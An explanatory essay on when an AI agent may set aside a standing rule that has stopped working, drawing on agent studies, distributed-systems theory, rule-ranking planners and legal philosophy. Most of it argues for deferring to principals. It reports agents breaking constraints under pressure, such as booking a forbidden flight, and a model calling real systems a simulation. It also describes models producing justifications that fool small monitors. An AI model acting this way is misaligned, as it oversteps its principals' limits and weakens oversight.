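# When an AI agent should proceed past a standing rule that has stopped working

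## What it means for a rule to stop working

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps. It runs commands, edits files and sends messages, and uses the results to choose its next step. The people who deploy agents give them standing rules, such as "Run the tests before committing", which are meant to apply to every case until someone withdraws them. The agent should nearly always follow the rule. The difficult cases are the few in which circumstances have changed and the rule no longer does what its author wanted, but nobody has withdrawn it.

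A software agent might work overnight with nobody watching, under a standing rule never to release code until a named reviewer approves the change. On Monday evening it finishes a change and requests approval. But the reviewer left the company on Friday and the IT department has closed their account, so no approval will come. The company is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Releasing the code anyway would be an *override*, an action against the wording of a rule that is still formally in force.

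Ordinary software teams run into this. GitLab's *Approval rules with users that have their access revoked could become impossible*, a bug report on a platform where teams store and review code, describes a case in which someone adds a developer to a project, creates a rule that requires that developer's approval, and then removes the developer. The proposed change "can never be merged". The reporter suggested that the platform ignore approvers who have lost access, so that anyone else named in the rule could approve, and show a warning if the rule becomes impossible to satisfy.

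### Three kinds of failure

A rule is *unsatisfiable* when no available action can meet it. For example, an employee must file expenses through a web form by the 30th, but the IT department took the form offline on the 28th. Coding agents encounter such rules in their instruction files, the project-specific guidance they read at the start of every session. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes a file in the repository of OpenAI's Codex tool that for 24 days contained an instruction to update a document the maintainers had already deleted. A set of rules can also be unsatisfiable even when each rule can be satisfied on its own.

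A rule *blocks indefinitely* when it makes the agent wait for an event that will not happen. A nurse tells a patient not to eat until she comes back, then goes off shift and forgets to tell anyone. (A driver at a jammed red light is in the same position.)

Despite the wording of GitLab's bug report, the closed-reviewer rule is a blocking rule, like the one in the nurse example. The agent can obey "Never release until the reviewer approves" by waiting forever. The rule becomes part of an unsatisfiable set only if the company has also told the agent to release by Friday. An agent under a blocking rule can always comply by doing nothing, whereas an agent under an unsatisfiable set breaks an instruction whatever it does, even if it does nothing.

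The remaining kind is a rule whose *purpose has lapsed*. The agent can still follow it, but doing so no longer achieves what the rule was for. For example, an office keeps its west blinds down because of glare on monitors that it replaced years ago. This is the hardest failure to notice, because nothing visibly goes wrong. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse et al., 2026) examines a project whose instruction file gave a command for running certain tests. The maintainers moved the tests in July 2026 but didn't update the command in two later edits of the file. Agents ran the old command in 78 of 80 runs. It executed no tests, but the shell often reported success because of the way the agents trimmed the output.

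Xu and Wu distinguish rules such as "Run the tests before you commit" from lines such as "Use print() for progress messages", which is worded like a rule but records how the code looked when someone wrote it. An agent can check the second kind against the code. They built 40 small projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. One of the two agents, Claude Code, pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. This wasn't obviously a mistake, since a file that disagrees with the code might record a migration the team has planned but not started. When the user added one sentence giving existing code precedence over documentation, 91.4% of choices followed the code. An agent can therefore notice that a rule looks out of date without having permission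 to act on that, and these agents lacked permission until the user gave it.

### Costly rules, refusals and silence

Suppose instead that the reviewer is on holiday until Thursday, so the release slips by three days and a customer complains. The rule has drawbacks here, but it still works, because the approval will come if the agent waits. The principal should decide whether a three-day delay is acceptable. Agents do break rules solely because following them would lead to worse results. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) targets agents that understand a constraint and violate it anyway when doing so improves a performance figure.

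A refusal is even further from a failure of the rule. If the reviewer reads the change and rejects it, the code stays unreleased, as it does with a closed account, but the rule has worked. On GitHub, another code platform, a reviewer can approve or reject a waiting job, and a rejection makes the whole workflow fail.

Silence is the awkward case, because it fits a busy reviewer and a departed one equally well at first. Some arithmetic helps. Let $p$ be the agent's initial probability that the reviewer is still there, and let $r$ be the chance that a reviewer who is there answers on any given day. After $k$ silent days, the probability that the reviewer is still there is

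$$\frac{p(1-r)^k}{1-p+p(1-r)^k}.$$

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses this update for an agent searching records that may not contain what it needs, and the same update applies to waiting. If the probability starts at $p=0.95$ and the reviewer usually answers promptly ($r=0.5$), it falls to 37% after five silent days and 2% after ten. With a slow reviewer ($r=0.1$), it is still 87% after ten. An agent that doesn't know how fast its reviewer normally answers therefore can't learn much from waiting, but looking up whether the account still exists would settle the matter in seconds.

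### What the agent can do

The agent has five options: wait, ask someone, do other work in the meantime, stop and report, or override the rule. The first four leave the release decision to the principal.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) models how an agent weighs the information it could get by asking a human against the interruption and delay. In each period of Wang and colleagues' model, the agent can search for the missing information, ask a human, or work on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. Somewhat surprisingly, an agent with plenty of other work left can do better by asking sooner, because the human can answer while the agent is busy. But the model assumes the human has some chance of being available in every period, so any question that stays open is eventually answered. It therefore doesn't cover a closed account, where no answer will come.

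That gap is a practical problem because asking can fail in the same way as the original rule. *Escalation* means passing a decision to someone with authority to make it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines it as an interruption that suspends the agent until the higher authority responds. Under that definition, an agent that escalates to a second closed account is stuck again. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that reduces this problem by sending the approval request automatically. While the release waits for approval, the agent can take up other tasks or tell the user what is pending.

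Waiting can also be specified well or badly. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) describes a scheme in which every hold records the event that would end it, a deadline, and what happens if the deadline passes: denial, escalation, or an outcome openly left unresolved. Expiry never authorises the action. If the awaited event arrives, the system rechecks every condition, because someone may have revoked the permission in the meantime. GitHub similarly fails a job that nobody approves within 30 days. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) rules out external action while authorisation is unknown, though the agent may still ask for authorisation. None of these designs lets the agent override the rule because time has run out. That seems right for a code release, but it is harder to defend where the waiting itself does serious harm, which is the situation the legal plea of necessity exists for.

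Stopping and reporting is useful beyond the current task. In the 732 runs that Mehtiyev and colleagues analysed, agents generally got past the outdated line in the instruction file within a few steps, but none repaired the file. Every later session that needs the line will hit the same problem, and the maintainers may never hear of it.

### Two errors, and why they trade off

An agent facing a rule that may have stopped working can make two mistakes. It makes a *wrong override* if it proceeds past a rule that still works, and a *needless wait* if it stays stopped at a rule that no longer works.

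GitLab has had to choose whether an approval rule that is impossible to satisfy should block a change or let it through. According to its help page *Merge request approvals*, a rule is impossible to satisfy if, for instance, the only eligible approver wrote the change, or the rule requires more approvals than there are eligible people. GitLab marks such a rule "Auto approved" and stops holding the change back, which engineers call failing open. Security teams disliked this, and GitLab's *Fail closed for invalid Security Policy approval checks* describes the remedy. If such a rule comes from a security policy, GitLab blocks the change until someone fixes the rule. The defaults differ because a security team would much rather put up with a needless wait than let an unchecked change through.

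Another reason to be wary of failing open is that the review still had a purpose after the reviewer's account was closed. The code may contain a bug that a second reader would catch. An agent may correctly conclude that the approval can never come, but that doesn't show that its principal would want the release.

Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, explains why an agent can't simply avoid both errors. *Beyond detection rate* describes in its primer an observer whose evidence tends to be stronger when a signal is present, though the ranges of evidence with and without the signal overlap. The observer sets a criterion and answers "present" whenever the evidence exceeds it. For an agent, the signal is that a rule has failed, and answering "present" means overriding the rule. A lower criterion makes the agent wait needlessly less often but override more rules that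 were working, and a higher one does the reverse. Only better *sensitivity* ($d'$), a measure of how far apart the two ranges are, can reduce both errors together.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) applies this to language-model agents, on tasks where the agent should either act or hold back. Between two generations of DeepSeek's models, sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of task apart, barely changed (1.27 to 1.32), while the criterion shifted towards acting (0.49 to 0.76). Under the standard formulas, those figures imply that the newer model held back on about 8% of the tasks where it should have acted, down from 13%, and on about 46% of the tasks where it should have held back, down from 56%.

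Where the criterion belongs depends on the costs. If the agent could only override or wait, it should override when the probability that the rule has failed, and that the principal would want it to proceed, exceeds

$$\frac{C_{\text{override}}}{C_{\text{override}}+C_{\text{wait}}},$$

where the two $C$s are the costs of a wrong override and a needless wait. If an unreviewed release would be 19 times as bad as a needless wait, the threshold is 95%. Whenever somebody is reachable, asking will usually beat a gamble at those odds. Nor can a developer count on training to improve sensitivity and leave the criterion where it was: in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), supervised training raised sensitivity and moved the criterion along with it.

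### Why the agent is a biased judge

All this assumes that the agent weighs its evidence without bias. An agent whose training rewarded finishing tasks has an incentive to conclude that the rule has failed, because that conclusion lets it continue. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* describes the basic effect in monkeys judging a visual stimulus. A larger reward for one answer shifts their decision criterion, so they choose that answer more often for the same stimulus.

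Under pressure, a language model may produce reasons for breaking a rule that still works. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes a travel-planning agent with a no-flights rule and a user who had to reach Tokyo by 09:00. The agent searched the trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, retried, and then reasoned: "I must prioritize the user's arrival and book a flight as an exception." The rule still worked, but it conflicted with the goal. The correct response was to explain that no permitted route existed, which the agent did when the researchers removed the urgency. Across the paper's tests, GPT-4o's rate of keeping to constraints fell from 0.711 to 0.545 under high pressure, while its task success rose from 0.609 to 0.690. Asking the model to criticise its own plan first didn't help. The figures may not carry over to current agents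 because the models are old and the pressure was only text.

The pattern has continued since those models. In September 2026 Anthropic examined a long run in which one of its models kept treating real systems as part of a simulation. When separate copies of the model were shown each piece of evidence by itself, they read 79% of it as a sign of a real system. During the task, the model did so about 1% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair, since the copies were asked directly and the working model often didn't raise the question. Still, the working model described the evidence as simulated in 72% of its steps. Reminders of the task's limits also lost their effect quickly. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when the reminder was three turns back.

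Having a second model check the agent's reasoning only partly solves the problem. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a small model towards behaviour that its written principles later forbade, and it learned to produce plausible justifications for breaking them. A monitor of the same size caught many violations when it saw only the final answer, but it approved some of these when it also saw the reasoning. A much stronger monitor was almost never fooled, but developers often use small ones because they are cheap and fast. For the closed-reviewer case, this suggests that whoever checks the agent's conclusion should see the account record first, and the agent's argument later or not at all.

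## What computing theory says about deadlock, dead signals and rules that cannot all be met

Often an agent has no account record showing whether a reviewer has gone, and must judge from the wait alone. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the 1960s, because programs that share a machine or network constantly wait for one another.

### Waiting in a circle

A *deadlock* is a state in which each party waits for another and none can move. Suppose one coding agent has locked the release branch and is waiting for the test server, while a second agent has the test server and is waiting for the branch. Each could finish if the other let go. Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, in *System Deadlocks* (1971), give the example of four cars at the corners of a square, each needing the space that the next one occupies. They list four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to arise:

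- *Mutual exclusion*: only one task can use a resource at a time.
- *Hold and wait*: tasks keep what they have while they wait for more.
- *No preemption*: nobody can take a resource from a task that hasn't finished with it.
- *Circular wait*: in a closed chain of tasks, each holds something that the next is requesting.

A designer can therefore prevent deadlock by removing any one of the four conditions. Mutual exclusion usually has to stay, since two programs can't safely edit the same file at once. Making every task request everything it needs at the start removes hold and wait, though resources may then sit idle for long periods. Making a task give back what it holds whenever the system refuses it something removes the no-preemption condition. If all tasks must request resources in one fixed order, no circle of waiting tasks can form. For the two coding agents, a rule to lock the branch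 before booking the server would prevent deadlock.

Two agents that both give resources back and try again can repeatedly end up in the same deadlock, while looking busy the whole time. Course notes from the University of Virginia call this livelock.

Detection lets the four conditions occur and looks for a circle of waiting tasks. The system draws an arrow from each resource a task holds to each one it is requesting. If there is only one resource of each type, a closed loop of arrows means there is a deadlock. If there are several interchangeable resources of a type, a loop may be harmless, because a task outside it might release one. For example, a change that needs approval from any one of five reviewers isn't stuck just because one reviewer is. For interchangeable resources, Coffman and colleagues describe a check that finds a task whose requests can be met, treats it as finished, and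 counts the resources it held as available. The check repeats this until no other task can finish, and any tasks left are deadlocked.

After detecting a deadlock, the system must still either break the circular wait by aborting one of the tasks or take a resource away by force, which removes the no-preemption condition. Coffman and colleagues assign a penalty to taking away each type of resource and search for the set of removals that clears the deadlock with the lowest total penalty. Taking the processor from a task has a low penalty, because the system can save the task's state and restore it later. Where removal would destroy work, the penalty may be effectively infinite.

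Forced release is the closest thing in this theory to an override. The operating system carries it out, because it has authority over every task and can see which tasks are waiting for which. The stuck task never takes the resource it needs on its own. That seems right for software agents too, since an agent that sees only its own wait can't tell whether it is deadlocked or just waiting its turn.

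The closed-reviewer case isn't a deadlock in this sense. The reviewer who left isn't waiting for anything, so there is no loop to find.

### Safety, liveness and doing nothing

Manolios and Trefler, in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, credit the computer scientist Leslie Lamport with distinguishing safety properties from liveness properties. A *safety property* requires that nothing bad ever happens, as in "Never release code without approval." A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, as in "Every request for approval eventually gets an answer." Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, proved that every property of a program's behaviour combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Get the code approved and then release it" combines never releasing before approval with eventually releasing.

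An agent that does nothing will never release unapproved code or delete the wrong file. Hillel Wayne writes in the newsletter Computer Things that a system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties. It can still fail a liveness property, such as the requirement that a release eventually happens. A developer who tested an agent only against prohibitions would therefore pass one that never started work.

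"Release by Friday" is technically a safety property, even though it sounds like a demand for something good, because there is a definite moment on Friday night when the agent has broken it. According to an encyclopedia article on WordDisk, the same is true of any requirement that something good happen within a specific time. So doing nothing satisfies every rule that only forbids actions, but it can break a deadline, like the Friday one in the closed-reviewer case.

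Liveness properties are also hard to check. When a program breaks a safety property, an observer can point to the step where it happened. According to lecture slides on Alpern and Schneider's paper, also titled *Defining Liveness*, no partial run is beyond repair under a liveness property, because the good thing could always happen later. However long the reviewer has been silent, an answer tomorrow would still count as "eventually". An agent therefore can't tell from waiting alone that a rule blocks indefinitely. It needs either outside evidence, such as the account record, or an assumption about how long answers take.

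A *timeout*, a fixed period after which a waiting system treats the awaited event as failed, builds in such an assumption. It replaces "eventually" with a limit such as GitHub's 30 days, and 30 days of silence can disprove the claim that a reply will come within that limit. But a designer chose the limit, so a reply that misses it is late only by the designer's standard, and the reviewer may still be about to respond.

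### A dead process looks like a slow one

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), showed that no protocol can guarantee that a group of processes ever reaches a decision if even one of them might stop and nothing is assumed about timing. The processes are running programs that exchange messages and must all settle on the same value, 0 or 1. A group of databases deciding whether to save or discard a transaction faces this problem. The result holds even if the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once. Assuming nothing about timing means that a message can take any length of time to arrive, a process can run arbitrarily slowly, and the processes have no shared clock.

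The proof constructs a run in which the group stays undecided forever. It first shows that some starting position leaves both outcomes open. If the processes' initial values always fixed the outcome, changing those values one process at a time would lead from a position fixed at 0 to one fixed at 1, so at some point changing a single process's value would flip the result. But that process might be the one that has died. The others would then see the same thing in both positions and have to decide the same way, which is a contradiction.

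The proof then shows that the group can always delay its decision. If it couldn't, there would be a critical point at which the order of two steps settled the outcome. Steps taken by two different processes don't affect each other, so their order can't matter. If both steps belong to one process and it goes silent at that point, the others have to decide without it, in case it is dead. But it may only be slow, and its next steps could still lead to either outcome, so the others can't safely choose one.

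Fischer and colleagues noted that the protocols used by databases of this kind all seemed to have a "window of vulnerability", a period in which one slow or unreachable process could make everything else wait indefinitely. Their theorem shows that every such protocol must have one. An approval rule that names one reviewer has a similar window, from the moment the agent sends the request until the answer arrives.

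The paper stresses that its result doesn't make such problems unsolvable in practice, and it gives a protocol that works if a majority of the processes are alive at the start and none dies along the way. No process needs to know beforehand which others are dead, because each waits until it has heard from enough others to make up a majority. By loose analogy, a rule that accepts any three of five reviewers is much less likely to fail when people leave than one that names a single person, and an agent would do well to check who is available before it starts.

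In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Chandra and Toueg instead gave each process a *failure detector*, a component that lists the processes it suspects have crashed and is allowed to be wrong. They described detectors by their completeness (whether they eventually suspect every crashed process) and their accuracy (how far they avoid suspecting working ones). Typically, each process sends regular "alive" messages, and the detector suspects the sender if a message is late. If the message then arrives, the detector drops the suspicion and allows that sender more time in future.

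A group can reach a decision even if its failure detectors make infinitely many mistakes, as long as a majority of its processes are working. It is enough that some working process eventually suspects each crashed process for good, and that all working processes eventually stop suspecting one particular working process. If the detectors don't meet these conditions, the group may never decide (a loss of liveness), but its members will never decide on different values (so safety still holds).

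This works because a suspicion is easy to take back. Chandra and Toueg require that a process everyone wrongly believes dead can carry on working correctly. An agent that suspects a silent reviewer is gone could likewise send a reminder or contact a manager while the release stays blocked. A harsher system, Isis, forced any wrongly suspected process to crash, so that the detector always turned out to be right. An agent with administrator rights would be following the Isis approach if it closed a slow reviewer's account and then reported the reviewer as gone.

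### Leases and fencing tokens

Some systems allow an action to go ahead when no reply comes. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time. In the paper's file system, a computer that keeps a copy of a file holds a lease on it, and the server needs that computer's approval before anyone can change the file. If the computer has crashed, the server waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change. With a ten-second lease, a crashed computer delays others by at most ten seconds.

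This is acceptable because both sides know the term in advance. When the lease ends, the holder stops relying on its copy, even if it has lost contact with the server. An ordinary approval rule has no such agreement, because nobody told the reviewer that their authority to block a release would expire. But a principal could write a time limit into the rule: "The reviewer may hold up a release for two working days." An agent could then release the code on the third working day without overriding the rule.

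A short lease limits the delay that a dead holder causes, but live holders have to renew it more often. On the system that Gray and Cheriton measured, a ten-second lease cut the traffic from this checking to a tenth of what it would have been with no leases, and the total load on the server was within 5% of what endless leases would have produced. They contrast this with the Andrew file system, which in effect granted endless leases. When Andrew's server couldn't reach a computer, it let changes go ahead anyway, so that computer could go on using an outdated file for up to ten minutes.

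Leases depend on clocks. If the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, the server may change a file that the holder still treats as current. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) shows that leases can fail even when clocks are accurate. A program might take a lease on a shared file and then freeze, perhaps because its language runtime has paused it to free memory. The lease expires, and a second program takes over and writes to the file. The first program then resumes as if no time had passed and overwrites the second one's work. Checking the lease just before writing doesn't help, because the program can freeze between the check and the write. The network can also delay the write. In one incident at GitHub, packets arrived about 90 seconds late.

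The remedy is a *fencing token*, a number that goes up each time the lock service grants the lease. In Kleppmann's example, the first program gets 33 and the second gets 34. When the first program resumes and sends its write with number 33, the storage server rejects the write because it has already received 34. The timeout was mistaken, since the first program was only slow, but the file is unharmed and the program just has to redo its work.

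The storage server has to check every token for this protection to work, but neither program needs better judgment. Similarly, a company's deployment server could keep a number that goes up whenever a reviewer's decision or permissions change, and reject any release that carries an old number. A late objection would then stop a release that the agent had prepared assuming no one would object.

But a fence works only if it can block an action before it takes effect. It can't stop an email the agent has already sent or a car that is already in the junction. Kleppmann tells programmers to ask what would happen if a lock failed. The result might be five cents of duplicated computing or a patient receiving the wrong dose of a drug. Where the harm is serious and no fence is possible, the guess that the other party is dead has to be reliable.

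### How long to wait at a red light

Take a driver at a red light that may have broken down. Suppose the light is dead with probability 0.01. Otherwise it turns green after an exponentially distributed wait with a mean of 60 seconds, which means that its chance of changing in the next second is the same however long the driver has already been there. After $t$ seconds of red, the update used earlier for the silent reviewer gives

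$$P(\text{dead}\mid t)=\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\,e^{-t/60}}.$$

The probability is 0.07 after 120 seconds, 0.60 after 300 and 0.996 after 600. If a wrong override is 100 times as bad as a needless wait, the earlier threshold formula gives 100/101, or about 0.990. The probability reaches that level when $e^{t/60}=9900$, at about 552 seconds.

The threshold is more sensitive to the mean wait than to how bad a wrong override would be. Making a wrong override ten times as bad adds only 138 seconds, while doubling the mean wait doubles the threshold, to 1,104 seconds. If a driver assumed a mean of 60 seconds when the true figure was 120, and set off at 552 seconds, there would be only about an even chance that the light was dead. So it helps to find out how the signal normally behaves before working out exactly how bad each mistake would be.

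The starting probability can change quickly too. In a power cut, like the one in San Francisco that left driverless cars facing dark signals, many lights fail together, and a driver who has just passed several dead ones should start well above 1%. Starting from 50%, the threshold falls to 276 seconds. (Some traffic laws spare drivers the calculation by stating a waiting time.)

Many lights run on a fixed cycle, which makes it much easier for a driver to tell when one is dead. Suppose a working light turns green once every 90 seconds and skips a green only once in 10,000 cycles. One full cycle without a green raises the probability that the light is dead from 1% to 99%, just past the threshold. With the exponential wait, 90 seconds of red would raise it only to 4%.

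A human approver, at the other extreme, has no regular cycle and many ordinary reasons for a long silence. Suppose the mean wait for an answer is one hour, and keep the same starting probability and costs. If the waits are exponential, the threshold comes after 9.2 hours. Now suppose the chance of still having no answer after $t$ hours is $1/(1+t)^2$. The mean is still one hour, and half the answers arrive within 25 minutes, but an occasional one takes days. The threshold then comes after 98 hours, or about four days. An approver's average response time is therefore not enough to set a timeout, because the slowest answers matter most and an agent will usually have seen very few of them.

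All of these figures concern the light, and a dead light doesn't show that the road is clear. A light stuck on red in one direction may be green in the other, in which case the crossing traffic has good reason to keep coming. Suppose the driver is 99% sure that the light is dead and, on separate evidence, 90% sure that the junction is clear. The probability of both is about 89%, well short of the threshold. Waiting longer can't raise it above 90%, so the driver has to look at the road. Similarly, a reviewer's silence doesn't show that the code is free of bugs.

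### When no plan keeps every rule

Suppose a car is stuck behind a stalled vehicle on a road with a solid centre line. The driver can't get past without crossing the line, and waiting won't help if nobody is coming to tow the vehicle. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) states that designers generally can't guarantee that every rule will be met under all conditions, and it attaches a penalty to breaking each one.

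Earlier planning software looked for a plan that met the whole specification and reported failure if there was none. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) instead proposes *least-violating planning*, in which the software keeps the most important rules and temporarily breaks some of the less important ones. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) presents such a planner for a car. Its highest-ranked rule is to stay off the pavement, followed by not crossing a solid line. Driving on the correct side and not crossing a dotted line share the lowest rank. The planner scores each route on each rank, counting solid-line crossings and measuring the time spent on the wrong side.

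The planner then compares routes one rank at a time, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. Crossing a solid line once is therefore worse than any amount of driving on the wrong side of the road. One simulated route scored (0, 1, 25.17), meaning it kept off the pavement, crossed a solid line once and scored 25.17 on the lowest rank. The researchers also ran the planner on a golf cart in Singapore, without the solid-line rule, and the cart moved into the oncoming lane to pass a stalled car.

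Rules can seem impossible to meet together only because the planner hasn't searched long enough. In one simulation, the best route after 60 seconds of computing scored 28.3 on the lowest rank. After 120 seconds, the planner had found a better but much longer route that scored 1.6. An agent that tries three approaches and concludes that no permitted one exists may have made the same mistake. The planner in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) starts with every rule in force. In one scenario it found no solution that way, so it relaxed the minimum-speed rule and tried again.

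Reyes Castro and colleagues' planner considers only routes that reach the destination and picks the one that breaks the rules least, so it never ranks arriving against obeying the rules. The simulated car travels at a constant speed, so it can't stop and wait. That is a reasonable simplification for studying route planning, but it would be a poor model for an agent that already leans towards finishing its task.

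Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, treat getting past an obstacle as one more rule. Their *rulebook* is a set of rules with a ranking that may be incomplete. Each rule scores how badly an outcome breaks it, with zero for full compliance. A speed limit might score the time a car spends above 45 km/h, which gives a car that has already broken the limit a reason to slow down again, as a pass-or-fail rule would not. The rules don't forbid any outcome outright, so the car can always pick the least bad one.

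In one of their examples, a car has an obstacle in its lane. The table shows three of the car's options from that example, plus stopping well back, which is not in the example. A 1 means the option breaks that rule.

| Option | Fails to get past | Crosses the line | Passes or stops too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull up close behind | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross the line and pass with room | 0 | 1 | 0 |
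| Stop well back and wait | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Censi and colleagues rank getting past highest and leave the line and clearance rules unranked against each other. Both ways of passing are then better than pulling up close behind, but neither is preferred to the other. This is deliberate, so that manufacturers can settle details the specification's author doesn't care about. The car squeezes past if the line ranks above clearance, and crosses the line if clearance ranks higher. Stopping well back is the best option only if getting past ranks below both of the other rules. The choice between waiting and overriding therefore depends on where someone ranks the task, which the formalism doesn't determine.

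Even a complete ranking can be hard to defend. In another experiment, Censi and colleagues gave their planner false data showing that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close for the car to stop. When the ranking treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When the ranking put avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault above avoiding those that others caused, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, which avoided blame but made the impact faster. The researchers estimate that fully covering the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, and they regard almost every priority below human safety as open for discussion. They want public regulation, not engineers, to settle the important ones.

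A ranking also works only if the planner has the facts right. In a simpler example from the same paper, a car crosses a double solid line to avoid hitting an obstacle, which is the right choice only if nothing is coming the other way. The planner must also be right that the vehicle ahead has stalled. From behind, a stalled car looks much like one waiting for a light to change, and if it is only waiting, a planner following the same ranking will cross a solid line to overtake a queue.

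## Reasons to keep a rule that looks wrong, and the cost of writing exceptions in advance

A planner that ranks its rules may break any of them when every alternative scores worse. Legal philosophers have written at length about a stricter kind of obligation, in which a person follows a rule without weighing it against the alternatives. The arguments for it are good, and they apply to software agents at least as well as to officials.

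### Reasons the agent has to leave out

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". He answers, roughly, that an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by judging for themselves. For example, a patient usually does better to take the dose on the label than to work one out.

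Raz's account relies on *exclusionary reasons*, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, Heuer (2023) gives the example of a promise to meet a friend for lunch. The promise is a reason to go, and it also rules out acting on some reasons for not going, such as being a bit tired or getting a better offer from a neighbour. These are still reasons not to go, even though the promise excludes them. But a reason it doesn't exclude, such as an elderly relative urgently needing help, can outweigh the promise.

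In the closed-reviewer case, "Never release until the reviewer approves" presumably excludes both the customer's impatience and the agent's own opinion that the code is fine, since the company wanted somebody else's opinion of the code. It doesn't exclude the fact that the reviewer has left, which the agent should act on by reporting it. The agent's opinion is still excluded after the reviewer's account closes, because the company that made the rule is still there. An agent that reasons "nobody can review this, and it looks fine to me" may use the first of those reasons but not the second.

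Rules rarely list the reasons they exclude. Suppose the waiting code would fix a fault that is corrupting customers' records. One could say that the rule never excluded harm this serious. *Authority, Excluded Reasons and Moral Conflict* argues that weighty enough reasons can defeat a legitimate directive even if the directive excludes them. *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* cites another critic, Noam Gur, who denies that it is reasonable to exclude valid reasons completely. On any of these views, someone has to judge how bad the corruption is, and the exclusion was meant to keep the agent from making such judgments. A company that cares about the answer should say in advance which harms justify setting the rule aside.

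Raz's version also concerns the reasons an agent acts on, which are hard to establish for a language model that can produce a plausible justification for almost anything. *In defense of exclusionary reasons* (2021) avoids this problem by defining exclusion through what can justify a choice, and it draws on social roles and organisations for support. A company can apply that version directly by refusing to accept "the code looked fine" as grounds for a release, whatever produced the agent's decision.

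### Rules that bind where they miss their purpose

A minimum driving age of sixteen keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes rules as generalisations that nearly always give the wrong result in some cases. People can treat such a generalisation as a rule of thumb and ignore it whenever it doesn't serve its purpose, or they can treat it as *entrenched*, meaning that its wording gives them a reason to comply even then. Schauer counts only entrenched generalisations as real rules. His most striking example is *United States v. Locke*, in which an obviously misdrafted law required people to file papers "before December 31". The plaintiffs filed on December 31, and the Supreme Court enforced the deadline as written.

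Schauer doesn't regard rules that cover too much or too little as defective, as DeCew notes in a review of his book on rules. A working rule sometimes produces a bad result, so one bad result isn't enough to conclude that the rule has stopped working.

Schauer's main argument is that following a rule can produce fewer mistakes than letting officials depart from it. He asks whether it could be immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand decisions to one that makes ten. If officials make six when they follow a rule and ten when they are free to depart from it, following the rule is better, even though each of the six looks avoidable when it happens. Seeing one of those mistakes is not a good reason to abandon the rule, because a single case doesn't show which procedure makes fewer mistakes overall.

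Schauer says in a footnote that counting mistakes is not enough, because some may do more harm than others. Suppose the six mistakes under strict obedience are all needless waits, while the ten under free judgment are two needless waits and eight wrong overrides. If a wrong override is 19 times as harmful as a needless wait, obedience does 6 units of harm and judgment does 154. If a needless wait is 19 times as harmful as a wrong override, obedience does 114 units and judgment only 46, despite the extra mistakes. The case for obedience therefore depends on the job and on the agent's record. A company can estimate that record by running the agent on old cases, which is harder to do with police officers.

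People who know why a rule exists won't necessarily obey it. *The Deceptive Nature of Rules* considers drivers who understand that a traffic rule is only a rough calculation of how to travel safely. A rational driver must then make a separate assessment, which brings back the errors the rule was supposed to prevent. Explaining a rule's purpose to an agent carries the same risk, but an agent that doesn't know the purpose can't tell when it no longer applies.

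Schauer's second argument is about authority, and it would hold even if the agent made fewer mistakes than its principal. He imagines a police officer who concludes, perhaps correctly, that it would be best to tap a suspect's phone without the required court order. The law has exceptions for certain emergencies, but this case isn't one of them. An officer who goes ahead is revising the rule, which is someone else's job. Likewise, an agent might be right that the company should drop the review requirement for small changes, but it doesn't have the authority to drop it.

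Schauer says American judges treat a legal rule as a strong presumption, which gives way only to "a reason of great strength". Critics reply that a judge can't know whether such a reason exists without examining everything, and that the rule then has no effect on the decision. Schauer tentatively suggests that a judge can take "a peek", a quick check for anything obvious. In the closed-reviewer case, a peek would include looking up the account but not reconsidering whether code review is worthwhile.

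Schauer describes what he calls the *asymmetry of authority*. It can be rational for an agent to do what it thinks best, all things considered, and equally rational for the system's designer to prevent it, because the designer expects some of the agent's confident judgments to be wrong. With people, the usual means of prevention is punishment. Schauer thinks punishing every override, including those that turn out well, would be effective but psychologically hard to carry out. The alternative is to punish only mistaken overrides, but very severely. Under the earlier threshold formula, if the penalty makes a wrong override 999 times as bad for the agent as a needless wait, instead of 19 times, the confidence the agent needs rises from 95% to 99.9%.

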